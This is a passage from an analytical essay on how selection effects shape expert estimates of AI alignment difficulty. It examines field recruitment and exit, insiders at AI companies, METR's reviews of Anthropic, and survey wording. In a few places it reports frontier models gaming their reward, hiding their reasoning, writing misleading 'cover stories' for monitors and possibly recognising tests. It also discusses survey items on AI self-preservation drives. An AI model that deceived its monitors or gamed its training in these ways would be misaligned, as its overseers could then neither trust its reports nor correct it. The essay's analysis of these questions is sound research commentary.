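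If so, the filter has probably weakened. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Recent entrants give up less by joining, so their estimates of alignment difficulty should on average be closer to those of other machine learning researchers. A survey could test this by asking alignment researchers when they joined.

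Jobs often go to people whom the employer already knows. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that hiring an acquaintance is much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. Kaufman thinks a conversation in a hot tub at a student retreat probably led to his current job. Joining the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion takes place, also requires the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Employers and moderators can select for concern about AI without asking for anyone's catastrophe estimate, because people who thought the whole subject overblown would seldom have gone to the retreat or spent years posting on the forum.

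### Ahmed's study of the field's culture

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) is the most direct study of how recruitment and research in the field are connected. It examines four areas of the community's work: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed et al. argue that groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions) have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In their account, recruiting people and producing research then sustain each other.

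The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evening. The student learns more about AI risk at each step, but nearly everything that could confirm or correct their first impression comes from the community that created it.

According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the study also describes a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. The paper draws on the study to warn of a "monoculture" in which researchers share the same blind spots. It proposes clearer documentation and compulsory sharing of research materials, so that outsiders can check the community's claims. Ahmed told Hendrix about a related problem, having seen forum posts that advised people to play down their links to effective altruism.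 If readers can't see such links, they may count five estimates from one circle of friends as five independent opinions.

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott look at the same issue from the funders' side, comparing effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They find that in all three fields effective altruists aim to direct what knowledge is produced and to change what counts as expertise. A new funder in an established science has to deal with existing experts, but in AI safety the funders helped create the profession, so they had some influence over whose judgment would later count as expert.

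Ahmed, a critic of the field, regards many of its concerns as speculative, but the description broadly agrees with what Bergal, a supporter, says about recruitment. Its main limitation is that it explains how a community could maintain a mistaken belief but doesn't show that this one has. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure anyone's estimate of catastrophe risk, and they chose largely to exclude parallel communities, such as AI ethics researchers. Reputation and friendship matter in most sciences, so it is hard to know without a comparison whether alignment is unusual.

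Ahmed's later interviews also make the community look less uniform. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed describes members who come mainly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Most interviewees struck Ahmed as very earnest, and not all believed in longtermism or called themselves effective altruists. Some wore the movement's merchandise but said they just liked the community. These people may hold quite ordinary views about AI, but liking the community also gives them a reason to stay after they stop finding its arguments convincing.

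### Who leaves

A researcher who concludes that alignment will be fairly easy has less reason to keep working on it, and so does one who concludes that it is hopeless. The second may prefer to campaign against building advanced AI at all. If both kinds leave at the same rate, the field's opinions become more alike and the average may hardly move. If one kind leaves more often, the average moves without anyone who stayed having learned anything.

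Suppose ten researchers all begin with an estimate of 20%. After some years of study, five have lowered their estimate to 5% and five have raised it to 40%, so the average is 22.5%. Then three of the reassured leave for other work and one of the worried gives up. The six who remain average about 28%. Someone who surveyed the field at the start and end would probably conclude that studying alignment makes people more worried, even though most of the rise came from departures. If three of the worried and one of the reassured had left instead, the remaining six would average about 17%, and study would seem to reassure people.

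The clearest case of exit removed some of the field's pessimists. In the 44-response poll of people working on long-term AI issues, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. Those who gave MIRI as their employer averaged 80%, and those from OpenAI averaged 21%. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists MIRI's technical research as closed in 2024 and MIRI as an advocacy organisation from the same year. A survey of technical alignment researchers today would therefore miss many of the people who used to give the highest estimates, and its average would fall for that reason alone.

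People who left because they were reassured are harder to find. They have no organisation, and few would announce that they had stopped worrying and taken another job. MATS surveys its alumni but warns that responding is voluntary and that engaged and successful alumni are overrepresented in the replies. About 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of the programme, and the others may have left for any reason, from a job offer to a change of mind. Selection by exit very likely happens, but there isn't enough evidence to tell whether it has made the field's average view of alignment difficulty more or less pessimistic overall.

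The selection effect may also be fairly weak, because people with several reasons to do a job don't necessarily leave when they lose one. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider what would happen if the alignment community turned against mechanistic interpretability, which some people in that community already doubt is valuable. They expect that many researchers might leave and some funding might disappear, but that others would continue because they share the wider goals of interpretability research.

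### Which arguments get made

Selection can also act on arguments, which affects people who never join the field. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, explained in a January 2023 post why estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 seemed too high. In Sempere's view, a small, intelligent community has spent years producing convincing arguments for danger, and no community has put the same effort into finding arguments against it. A reader who fairly weighs everything in print will find more arguments for danger, even if a neutral search would have found equally good arguments on both sides.

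Sempere quotes a colleague who compares the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics. There are many more full-time apologists than full-time opponents, so the apologists have an answer to every common objection, and their critics often have not heard those answers. The apologists sincerely feel that they are winning. Similarly, someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks the chance is one in a million will not spend a career as a dissident in the field. Neuroscientists, machine learning engineers and policy specialists who "bounce off" leave behind only a first reaction, which an experienced advocate can usually rebut. If they worked on their case for years, it might be much stronger.

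The same imbalance affects conversations. Sempere reports that some advocates have observed that each newcomer has a different objection and that they can persuade people one at a time. A newcomer who brings one objection to someone with a hundred prepared replies will probably lose the argument, but that is little evidence of how all the objections together would fare against all the replies.

A plausible new argument for catastrophe can be much weaker evidence when people have searched hard for one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real and then hears such an argument. If a neutral search would produce one 60% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not, the argument triples the odds and the reader should move to about 14%. If a dedicated community would produce one 95% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when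 it is not, the same argument should move the reader only to about 6%.

Selection matters when a reader relies on the mere fact that an argument exists. A reader who can check an argument completely, as with a mathematical proof, doesn't need to know who found it or how hard they looked. But Sempere says arguments about AI can't be checked completely because they rest on imprecise concepts. Sempere gives an example from another field, the case for a tax on land value. Since nobody can make more land, the tax seems unable to distort anyone's decisions. Many people find this reasoning airtight, but the economist David Friedman found what looks like a flaw in it. The discount for selection should therefore be largest for long chains of abstract reasoning and much smaller for experiments that other people can repeat.

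Sempere also suspects social pressure, because people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI soon afterwards. This could reflect pressure, access to better information, or a tendency for worried people to move there. Much of Sempere's case is a reaction to a circle around MIRI and its associated training programmes between 2016 and 2019, and Sempere concedes that current safety researchers may hold more careful views.

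Sempere's colleague adds that the imbalance in arguments doesn't make a view wrong, since defenders of evolution also built up far more replies than most creationists read. A community can have most of the arguments because it looked harder for them or because it is right. Sempere's own estimate of the risk was about 10%, twice the median among machine learning researchers in ESPAI, so the argument is a better case against near-certainty than for ignoring the risk. Some selection also favors optimism. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard at the company than claims about its downsides.

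### Disagreement inside the field

Alignment researchers disagree with each other, so recruitment does not simply reproduce one opinion. The gap in the poll between MIRI, at 80%, and OpenAI, at 21%, is as wide as many gaps between professions. Some researchers, such as Quintin Pope, argue that alignment is tractable and call themselves optimists. Researchers also disagree about methods. Mechanistic interpretability is one of the field's largest areas of work, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided".

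It is much less clear how many people hold each view. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, whom the interviewer chose partly for their diversity of opinion and partly because they were easy to reach. Many of them criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. The interviewer warns readers to take the results lightly, and the results cannot show whether optimists make up a tenth or half of the field.

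This disagreement is good evidence against the claim that the field admits only pessimists. It is weaker evidence that selection has left the average opinion unchanged, because members of a group can disagree even if selection has shifted their average. Without MIRI and the respondents who gave no affiliation, the poll's average was still 28%, well above the 16% mean among machine learning researchers in ESPAI, although the poll's question covered more kinds of bad outcome. Sempere's colleague makes a similar point about Ben Garfinkel and Rohin Shah, who count as sceptics within the community but still think AI is a very big deal, and whom many people outside it would call worried.

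## Staff of AI companies and the outside evaluators who see their models

AI companies choose who sees their most advanced models, either by hiring people or by giving outsiders access. The people with the best evidence are therefore a selected group, so asking them may not get around the biases of the alignment field.

Staff and outside evaluators have substantial evidence. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that another, which Anthropic calls Model 2, did much of the company's coding and data generation in the summer of 2026, though the company had no plan to release it.

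Scientists can usually try to repeat a published experiment they doubt, but checking what Anthropic's staff say about Model 2 would require getting a job there. This restricted access also removes one of the better ways to correct for selection, asking people who saw the same evidence but went into other work. For unreleased models, almost the only such people are former staff and outside evaluators. That group could shrink further, since people at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

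### Pressures in both directions

People who take jobs at AI companies probably believe that building advanced AI can go well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic is a great fit for people who think the problems are important and difficult but solvable with the company's approaches. People who think alignment is easy have no special reason to join its safety teams, and those who think it is far beyond current methods may not want to join the company at all.

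The threshold model can include such an upper limit. Suppose, as before, that the population's estimates of the chance of catastrophe centre on 5%, and that only people above 10% join a safety team, so that the team averages 23%. If everyone above 50% then resigns, the team loses about 8% of its members and its average falls only to 20%, but the standard deviation of its opinions, in log-odds, falls from about 0.8 to 0.6. A poll of the remaining members would show close agreement, and nobody who thought catastrophe more likely than not.

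A count of resignations from AI companies would be a poor measure of how many people had lost confidence in alignment. Jacob Coxon, whose public resignation from Anthropic drew much attention in September, did not think the company was cutting corners on safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company to accept greater risks, which is a worry about deployment as much as about alignment. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that another Anthropic researcher left in February partly to write poetry.

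Competition also gives very worried people a reason to stay. If they think someone will build advanced AI whatever they do, they may prefer to help the company they consider most careful, even if they expect alignment to fail. Fortune (2026) reports that Samuel Marks of Anthropic thinks current techniques can push a model toward better behaviour but cannot be relied on to align it. He says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Working at an AI company is therefore weaker evidence of optimism about alignment than it first appears.

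Employees' financial stake is probably very large. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both aiming for share offerings that might break records, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic had gone public by late November, as Mills mentions. If the market valued such a company at $1 trillion, an employee who owned one hundred-thousandth of it would hold shares worth $10 million. Someone with that much at stake has a strong motive to believe that development can safely continue, or at least to keep any doubts private. The companies had a similar motive, since they were trying to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks.

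Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Any employee who owns shares would fail that test. Such employees may still be right, but there is good reason to give their warnings more weight than their reassurances, because warnings go against their financial interest.

### What staff said in 2026

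Mills's article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, partly for technical reasons. Models trained by trial and error get better at earning their reward by cheating, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

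This is among the most direct evidence about alignment difficulty, because it concerns whether developers can control systems they already have. It is much weaker evidence about how common the doubts are, because Mills gives no count behind "many" and some of the sources were outside the companies. Even if all the sources had worked at Anthropic, they would equal only about 2% of the number of staff who answered the company's own survey in 2026. People who are content with their employer's safety work also have little reason to talk to a reporter about it.

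The companies did not exactly contradict the sources. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the hardest safety work is still ahead, and that the company may slow down or hold back. The disagreement among insiders is perhaps more informative than either company's response, since some want to fix the problem and others want to stop. They all had much better access than the public and still reached different conclusions, so access alone does not settle how hard alignment is.

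Anthropic's survey partly avoids the problem of self-selected sources because it put the same questions to a large part of the workforce. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults. Besides the gap in expectations of a Nobel-level discovery, Sacher and colleagues found that over half of staff think AI will be capable of at least four-fifths of their present work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. Staff also reported larger gains already, with 59% saying that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

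Staff may expect more because they have seen better models, because people who expect fast progress apply to AI companies, or because AI is good at the kind of work they do. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, which counts a little against the first explanation. The questions were about capability, and expecting more capable AI does not imply a view of alignment difficulty. Someone who expects powerful AI by 2030 must think there is little time left to align it, but may also expect AI to do much of the alignment research.

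Companies also influence which insiders stay and what they say. Suppose a company dismisses several safety researchers for sharing confidential information, and the researchers say the company wanted to silence them. Outsiders would have little chance of finding out who was right, because the disputed information is confidential. Either way, the researchers would lose access to the company's models. If the remaining staff believed the researchers, rightly or wrongly, some would be more careful about voicing doubts, and outsiders would hear less concern than the staff actually had.

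### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside evaluators could in principle provide the missing comparison, because they can see a company's evidence without working for the company. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. One of the argument's eight claims is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to exist undetected. Four less ambitious claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training processes themselves and tests of the finished models. These could all be a little wrong for the same reason. For example, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

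In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

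The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They described the company's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

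A headline reporting that METR agreed the risk was low would therefore be accurate but quite misleading about alignment difficulty. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, its safety is very weak evidence about whether anyone could align a more capable one.

METR's access has improved. Six of its evaluators now work inside Anthropic, which cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). The company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

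The first results came in November, when METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had now judged the same generation of models with little access and then with a lot, and its overall verdict stayed the same. But the two reviews covered different kinds of risk, so comparing them can't show how access affected METR's opinion of alignment.

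METR's greater access also did not give other people more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgment much as they would otherwise have to trust the staff's.

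The independence of outside evaluators is disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people to be a meaningful check and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies shaped its process and some of its judgment calls. Few people outside the AI safety community have the skills to evaluate models, so evaluators may have been selected in much the same way as alignment researchers.

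METR's published criticism is evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever it reviews. In May 2026 it found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model and because there were no public reports of the model automating research in any key field. Outsiders could check some of that reasoning, so METR's agreement in May deserves more weight than agreement based on redacted evidence.

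Cotra (2026), who works at METR, proposes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators normally publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and notice if a company has picked an overly friendly evaluator. These scientists would come from a different milieu and gain much less than company employees from faster development. Publishing the evidence would therefore weaken the link between access and selection more than admitting a few extra evaluators would. But as the redactions in November showed, companies will resist when the evidence that matters most to risk is also what competitors would most like to see.

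### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how nuclear missiles came to be so precise in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). He found that the people who built and tested the guidance systems knew how much the tests left out, and had doubts about the official accuracy figures. People who were committed to the missile programme but took no part in producing the figures trusted them most, while opponents of the programme trusted them least. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

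*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same prediction to AI and concludes that readers should be sceptical of assessments of a technology by people with a political or financial stake in it. If the prediction holds, the most misleading confidence about alignment would come from executives, investors and business customers, who depend on the safety work without doing it.

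Some evidence from 2026 fits this pattern. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Employees at several companies told Mills that executives, who are a step away from the tests, seemed out of touch with the severity of the risks. But VandeHei and Allen report Coxon saying that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private, and Marks thinks that concern rises with seniority. If Coxon and Marks are right, executives only appear less concerned than people closer to the tests.

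In the staff survey, the people who build AI were far more confident of rapid progress than the public. This seems to point the other way, but MacKenzie's engineers doubted whether the missile would hit its target, and presumably few doubted that it would fly. The equivalent for AI is doubt about control, which people can have while being very confident about capability.

The trough also concerns uncertainty, which is different from pessimism. Someone whose estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone rises from 1% to 40% has become more worried and less certain, while someone who goes from 60% to 95% has become more worried and more certain. Staff who say they don't know how to control the next model therefore fit MacKenzie's pattern well, but staff who are nearly sure that it will kill everyone do not.

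Even if the staff closest to the models were clearly less confident in them than colleagues further away, closeness might not be the cause. Safety teams attract people who were already concerned, and their work then puts them close to the most troubling evidence, so selection alone could explain the difference. A company could investigate this fairly easily by asking all its staff how confident they are in its alignment methods, comparing the teams that test models with those that sell them, and repeating the question as new employees gain access.

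## What machine learning researchers know and say about alignment

Machine learning researchers are a useful comparison group for alignment researchers and company staff. Most of them did not choose their field because of a view about AI catastrophe, and those at universities usually don't depend on an AI company for their income. If general skill in machine learning made someone an expert on alignment difficulty, their answers would avoid much of the selection that affects the other groups.

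Machine learning researchers' skill clearly covers part of the problem. They know from training models how often a system learns something its designers didn't intend, and how hard it is to find out why. It is less clear that this experience tells them how a system more capable than people would behave, or whether today's methods of supervision would still work on it. Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy, one of the most pessimistic alignment researchers, who points out that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. The comparison is fair in that security specialists often break code its developers believed was safe. But a security specialist can prove the code is unsafe by breaking in, while alignment researchers can demonstrate failures only in current models, and much of the disagreement is about future ones.

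### What they say about difficulty

The 2023 ESPAI asked about difficulty fairly directly. Its 2,778 respondents had all published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. Some respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced system will do what people ask for rather than what they want. They then said how important the problem was, how valuable it was to work on today, and how hard it was compared with other problems in AI.

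Grace and colleagues report that 57% of respondents called alignment harder or much harder than other problems, and 54% thought it very important or among the most important problems in the field. These respondents rated it more important and more difficult than respondents in 2016 did, but they did not generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

These answers are consistent if respondents thought there was plenty of time. The survey's combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Someone who expects a problem to become urgent in 24 years can reasonably wait until the systems that raise it are closer. Even so, 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. But the survey defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of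 AI, which is much broader than Russell's problem.

The assumption that there was time now looks doubtful. Respondents expected it to be about 27 years before AI could solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, as Mills reported, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. This is only one of 39 tasks in the survey, and it is easy to pick out a bad forecast in hindsight. Still, machine learning researchers should have their greatest advantage in forecasting what AI can do. If their forecasts for other abilities were also much too late, the 2023 judgment that alignment could wait has lost most of its support.

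Several other questions were closer to what these researchers know from their work. About 61% thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a leading system's choices. 82% thought it likely that some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% thought it likely that some would frequently surprise people. Of the eleven such traits respondents considered, the median respondent gave only one, taking actions to attain power, less than an even chance.

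So they expected systems to be hard to understand and often surprising, but doubted that systems would have the trait most important to one prominent argument for extinction risk. Many alignment researchers would disagree with them about that trait. Everyday experience with the models of 2023 was a good guide to how hard models are to interpret, but probably a weak guide to whether future systems would have this trait.

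### How settled the extinction estimates are

ESPAI asked about outcomes as bad as extinction in four ways. Grace and colleagues gave every respondent who reached these questions the last one in the table and a randomly chosen one of the other three.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
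| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run impact of AI that outperforms people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming such AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The wording about loss of control describes a narrower event than the first wording, yet its median answer is twice as high. Random assignment should have produced groups with nearly the same opinions, so the wording is the most likely cause of the difference. The 2022 wave had the same medians of 5% and 10%, although only about 150 people answered each version.

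The doubling of the median also makes the effect look larger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them answer differently. Of the respondents who saw the general wording, 47% gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 51% of those who saw the wording about control, and that difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median.

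The 9% average in the last row is harder to explain. It should have been at least as high as the others, because "extremely bad" is if anything a broader category than extinction or permanent disempowerment, and respondents were told to assume that very advanced AI would exist. For this question they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have led them to assign more probability to the less extreme ones. Since the same people answered the other versions, some of them must have given estimates that are hard to reconcile.

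Forecasts of AI progress depended even more on wording. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date they gave for every occupation was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so it's odd that the dates are almost 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists. It was more than 60 years in all three published waves.

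These results suggest that many respondents had no considered estimate and produced a number when asked, since people with settled views give roughly the same answer however they are asked. The median chance given for extremely bad outcomes has been 5% in every published wave since 2016, but a group can keep giving roughly the same answer even if none of its members has thought hard about it. When another team asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2019, the median was 2%.

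Critics have objected to the survey's questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that many of the questions take the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are. The answers varied with the wording, which partly supports these critics. But no wording brought the median close to zero, so it would be wrong to say that the survey created the concern. The 5% is best read as "unlikely, but far from negligible", and not as meaningfully different from an estimate of 3%.

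AI Impacts does not appear to have published its 2024 survey by early December 2026, so its latest public figures are more than three years old, and opinion has probably moved. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which over half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but the two surveys' questions differ too much to show how far opinion has changed.

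### Why a top worry is not a probability

A survey by O'Donovan and colleagues seems at first to contradict ESPAI. They wrote to people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between 2020 and early 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. The sample is broader than ESPAI's because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted each of the 3,718 answers into up to three categories.

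Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Some answers may have mentioned both, so the combined share is between 4.0% and 7.4%. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. Karanam goes further in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writing that the survey suggests they are not.

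That conclusion doesn't follow from the question. Few homeowners would name fire as their top worry about their house, but most insure against it. People choose a top worry partly by how soon they expect the harm and how sure they are of it, and misinformation was already a problem in 2024. Even if every respondent had put the chance of extinction at 5%, nearly all could still have named something else as their top worry.

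The same pattern appears within a single survey, ESPAI. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals ranked only seventh by the share who chose "extreme". Yet the median probability given for extinction or something similar was 5% or 10%. The two surveys therefore agree fairly well when their questions are similar.

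The ranking of worries also depends on how finely the researchers divided them. Advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories. Adding them to existential risk and alignment would give up to 12%, more than any single category. But nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, so concern about what people do with AI was much more common by either count. One respondent wrote that they were worried about people's use of far less intelligent systems, not about a superintelligence going rogue.

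Some of this reflects expectations about capability. About 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. They were more likely to put existential risk or alignment first, but only about 5% did, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. A researcher who doubts that such systems will ever exist has little reason to worry about aligning them, but may still think aligning them would be extremely hard.

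### Familiarity with alignment concepts

Field surveyed 111 AI experts, asking them to rate their familiarity with four terms from alignment and four from machine learning on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Most of the people Field invited had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but this conflicts with the detailed results and understates respondents' familiarity with it.

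A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, or methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. It was 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. ESPAI also suggests that few machine learning researchers specialise in such questions. According to AI Impacts, only about 10% of respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest.

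Field then asked how far respondents agreed with various statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages for four of them were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
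| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The groups differ widely on whether people overstate the risk and whether humans can always switch AI off. They give similar answers on whether advanced systems will develop a drive for self-preservation, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Many academics and industry researchers therefore seem to expect such drives but think that people could deal with them. They may be confident because they have not considered how a capable system could resist or avoid being switched off. Their confidence may also come from experience of running computer systems, which people switch off all the time.

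They also disagree about how AI will develop. Most academics and industry researchers in Field's survey doubted that existing methods could produce AGI, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. In a separate survey of 475 AAAI members, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. People who expect AGI to need methods that nobody has invented may reasonably see no point in estimating how hard it will be to align.

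The column for safety researchers averages answers from very few people, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded Field's work. All of their averages, including those for five further statements, are multiples of one-seventh after rounding, so there were probably seven respondents. If so, none of them can have agreed that we can always turn AI off, because a single agreement would have raised the average above 1.29. People who applied for a fellowship in AI safety would be expected to reject the idea that the risk is overstated. A larger sample would probably show a gap in the same direction, but its size could be quite different.

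The same caution applies to their slightly lower familiarity with standard machine learning. The difference was largest for harder terms such as Markov random fields, which model dependencies among many variables. Senior alignment researchers at large laboratories may know as much machine learning as anyone in the other two groups.

### Whether unfamiliarity disqualifies them

Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, low estimates from machine learning researchers deserve little weight, because many of them have not examined the problem. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, only 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Some of this difference comes from the seven safety researchers. If all seven knew the term and none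 agreed with the statement, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, still only about half the figure for the others.

But familiarity explained very little of the disagreement about risk. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so knowing the term accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who are worried have more reason to read about the subject, so even this weak link doesn't show that reading made them worried.

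A vocabulary test may mainly measure whether someone belongs to a community. Astrologers would do much better than astronomers on a test of astrological terms, and high scorers would be more likely to believe in astrology, but that would not make astronomers unqualified to judge it. Cancer specialists would similarly outscore other doctors on a test of terms from cancer medicine, and there the specialists would deserve more trust. A reader cannot tell from the score alone which of these fields alignment resembles.

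Vocabulary can be a poor measure of knowledge, as Field's results for machine learning terms show. Among all respondents, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data, though most of them had presumably done this many times. Similarly, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, but far fewer knew the name of the argument for it.

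Not knowing some alignment terms matters much more than not knowing others. Anyone with a technical background can understand instrumental convergence from a short explanation and form an opinion of it. A researcher could know nothing about coherent extrapolated volition and still be a good judge of whether a training method works. Unfamiliarity with scalable oversight is more serious, because the difficulty of alignment depends heavily on whether people can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check. Researchers who have barely heard of scalable oversight research are poorly placed to say whether it will succeed, whether they are optimists or pessimists.

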